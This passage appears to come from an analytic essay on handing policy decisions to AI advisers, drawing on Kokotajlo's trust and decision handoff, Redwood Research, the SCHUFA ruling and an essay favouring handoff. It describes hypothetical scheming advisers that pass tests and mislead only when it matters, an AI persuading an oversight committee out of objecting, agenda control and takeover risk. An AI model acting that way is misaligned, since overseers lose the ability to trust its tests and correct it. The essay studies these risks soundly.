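The premise that nothing else does the same job is therefore the weakest of the three. It is convincing where an AI has replaced the other advisers, but doubtful where the minister can still compare the AI's advice with theirs. A minister who uses AI alongside other advisers has a reasonable defence, but it is the ordinary defence for listening to advisers and does not depend on the analogy with autopilots.

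### An adviser with aims of its own

People limit what human advisers may do partly because those advisers have aims of their own, whereas an autopilot has only the targets somebody has given it. If an AI adviser had aims of its own, it would be more like a human adviser, and we would learn less about it from tests.

Ice blocks an airspeed probe whether or not anyone is testing it. If an AI adviser's failures are likewise equally likely in tests and real crises, and it passes 1,000 test cases without a failure, the rule of three suggests that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. But an adviser that was hiding its aims, which AI researchers call *scheming*, might recognise the tests, pass all of them and mislead the ministry only when it mattered. The 1,000 passes would then be almost no evidence of safety.

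Daniel Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about AI. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Kokotajlo uses the term *trust handoff* for cases where AI systems could do people serious harm if they chose to, so people have to trust them not to. Kokotajlo gives the small example of having Claude write most of a program, in which it could have hidden security flaws without being noticed. The term usually refers to much larger cases, such as AI systems that could plausibly take over the world if they tried. An autopilot is different because it cannot choose to harm the passengers whose lives depend on it.

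A commenter on the post called the concept slippery, because a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet it seems odd to say the shareholders have handed them trust. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks are, and how far power is concentrated in a single AI. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and admitted being somewhat dissatisfied with the proposed terms. A ministry would probably find the commenter's questions easier to answer, because it can list its checks but can't easily say what its adviser could do if the adviser tried.

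An honest adviser can still have the wrong aims. Kokotajlo compares such an adviser to a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to the board or resist being fired, but who has a different attitude to risk. In the island crisis, an AI adviser might report every forecast truthfully but rank the responses as if c were 1, when the ministers would have chosen 10. The ministers might never notice, because nothing it told them was false.

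### Whether the decision stays with the minister

Defenders of AI advice can reply that the minister still makes the decision, and so has delegated nothing. A European court has considered a similar defence. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, SCHUFA told her the score but not how it had weighed the information behind it. SCHUFA argued that the companies receiving its scores made the decisions.

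The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The public would be in much the same position if a ministry could not explain its AI's ranking and the developer had taken no part in the decision.

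The ruling applies a law that protects individuals from automated decisions about them, so it does not cover advice on foreign policy. It also depends on how banks use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, along with how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate is an imperfect test of whether ministers are still thinking, because it also falls when the advice improves. A careful minister with an excellent adviser would follow nearly all of its advice. A drill with planted errors would help to show whether a low rate comes from good advice or from ministers who have stopped thinking.

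The experimental evidence on whether people rely too much on AI is mixed. In the puzzle experiments, most people who consulted a chatbot adopted its wrong answers. But *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A minister could therefore reject good advice out of overconfidence and still check too little to catch bad advice.

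Even a minister who weighs every recommendation carefully can choose only among the options presented to them. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe three ways people can lose control over collective decisions: the groups that decide may include fewer people, AI systems may join those groups, or AI may shape which alternatives reach them (*agenda control*). Their model tracks *decisive coalitions*, the groups that can settle a choice if their members agree.

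Imagine a committee of five ministers that decides by majority. Any three of them can settle a question, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems took two of the seats, only one of those groups would be entirely human. If an AI instead set the agenda, all five ministers would keep their seats and votes. But if it showed them only three of eight possible options, no majority could choose any of the other five options, and the ministers might not know they exist.

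Kokotajlo uses *decision handoff* for a state in which AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them. The post compares this to a child king who lets a grand vizier run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind, not the king's.

Decision handoff can happen without the AI overruling anyone. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, an oversight committee stops objecting to the AI's plans because each time it objected, the AI patiently explained why the committee was wrong and persuaded its members.

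A ministry could apply the vizier test by having ministers write down their preferred response before they see the AI's. If the two differ on 20 occasions and the government follows the AI on 18 of them, an outsider trying to predict the government's decisions would do better to study the AI than the ministers. The count would not show whether the AI persuaded the ministers with reasons they could check or whether they gave up. That matters for the ministers' agency, even though it doesn't affect the outsider's prediction.

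One reader of the post suggested adding *epistemic handoff*. If a president makes every decision but bases them all on an AI's briefings, the reader wrote, this "starts to feel a lot like decision handoff in disguise". The idea fits strategic advisers particularly well. Suppose the ministers in the island crisis dread fighting and set c at 10. Talks then rank first and sending warships ranks last, given the AI's estimate that sending warships carries a 20% chance of fighting. If the AI estimates that chance at 5% instead, sending warships scores 0.30 and ranks first. The ministers still choose the aim, the weighting and the response, but the AI's estimate changes which option ranks first.

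Leaders have long depended on briefings they could not check, so this kind of handoff is a matter of degree. The extent depends on how much of their information still reaches them without the AI selecting or summarising it, for example in a phone call to an ambassador.

### Whether to hand over, and when

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect most of the powerful people running AI programmes to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. These leaders might let AI systems run their own data centres and improve themselves while the risks were still high, yet insist on a human in the loop long after that person had become mostly an obstacle. The group is not confident about this, and says a period between the two handovers might make sense if the AI systems were honest but had different values from the people in charge.

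A ministry could easily make both mistakes by having officials sign every recommendation while giving the AI access to its networks. This would look cautious but wouldn't limit what the AI could do.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan in July. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors said that people should mostly be handing over to AI by the end of the scenario, but conceded that AI might not become philosophically competent enough by default.

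The plan's supplement on alignment covers a less fortunate world, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by a year at most. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the supplement predicts that companies will probably never hand over to AI deliberately, and that humans will instead become too slow to follow what is happening. It favors having a company measure how capable its systems are and then decide deliberately, though it says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result even of its own plan.

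Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has set out what would have to be true for a handover to go well. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Greenblatt gave three conditions for full decision handoff:

- The AI systems are wise and competent even on open-ended tasks that are extremely hard to check.
- They are really trying to do what people want on those tasks.
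- They are not seeking power for their own ends, or hardly at all.

Most public worry is about power-seeking, but Greenblatt thinks a lack of wisdom and effort on hard-to-check tasks may be a bigger obstacle. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* adds that the systems should remain *corrigible*, meaning they accept correction and shutdown through an official process, and that people should keep control of long-term decisions about values. It allows for partial deference, in which people keep making the strategic choices until AI systems can be trusted with them.

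These conditions describe a trustworthy system but give a ministry no way to recognise one. Redwood Research proposes testing AI systems on tasks that people can check and arguing that the results will carry over to tasks they cannot, but it does not expect this to provide high assurance. It still considers a rushed handover probably the best option if there is no time for anything safer. That reasoning depends on how bad the alternatives are, so it could be right in an emergency even if every premise of the argument against the autopilot comparison is true.

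*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further, arguing that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. It is a personal essay, written under a pen name during a visit to the research organisation Forethought. It argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. It also argues that an AI willing to revise its values would be less likely to preserve today's moral mistakes.

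The argument about speed assumes that the pace of change is fixed. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems that shared human values might be alarmed by the pace and slow it down.

Bentham's Bulldog would first want strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. They should also be good at philosophy, open to changing their values, coherent and highly intelligent, and should have proved themselves on lower-stakes work such as running a company. People would then spend a period making important decisions mostly in consultation with AI. The essay accepts that current systems lack consistent preferences, so by its own conditions nobody should yet hand over a decision like the one about the island. Starting with lower stakes resembles expanding an operating envelope as evidence accumulates. But running a company well would show that a system can pursue profit, which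 is little evidence that it would judge well whether to give up an island.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise people by arguing that on several views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them, and that people could keep control of the resources nearest to them. The essay also likens a handover to representative democracy, in which voters already pass power to others. This is a better comparison than the autopilot, because representatives choose aims as well as means and have aims of their own. But voters can replace their representatives at the next election, and other candidates have been preparing to take over. An equivalent for AI would need a date on which people could take back the decisions, and enough people who still knew how to make them.
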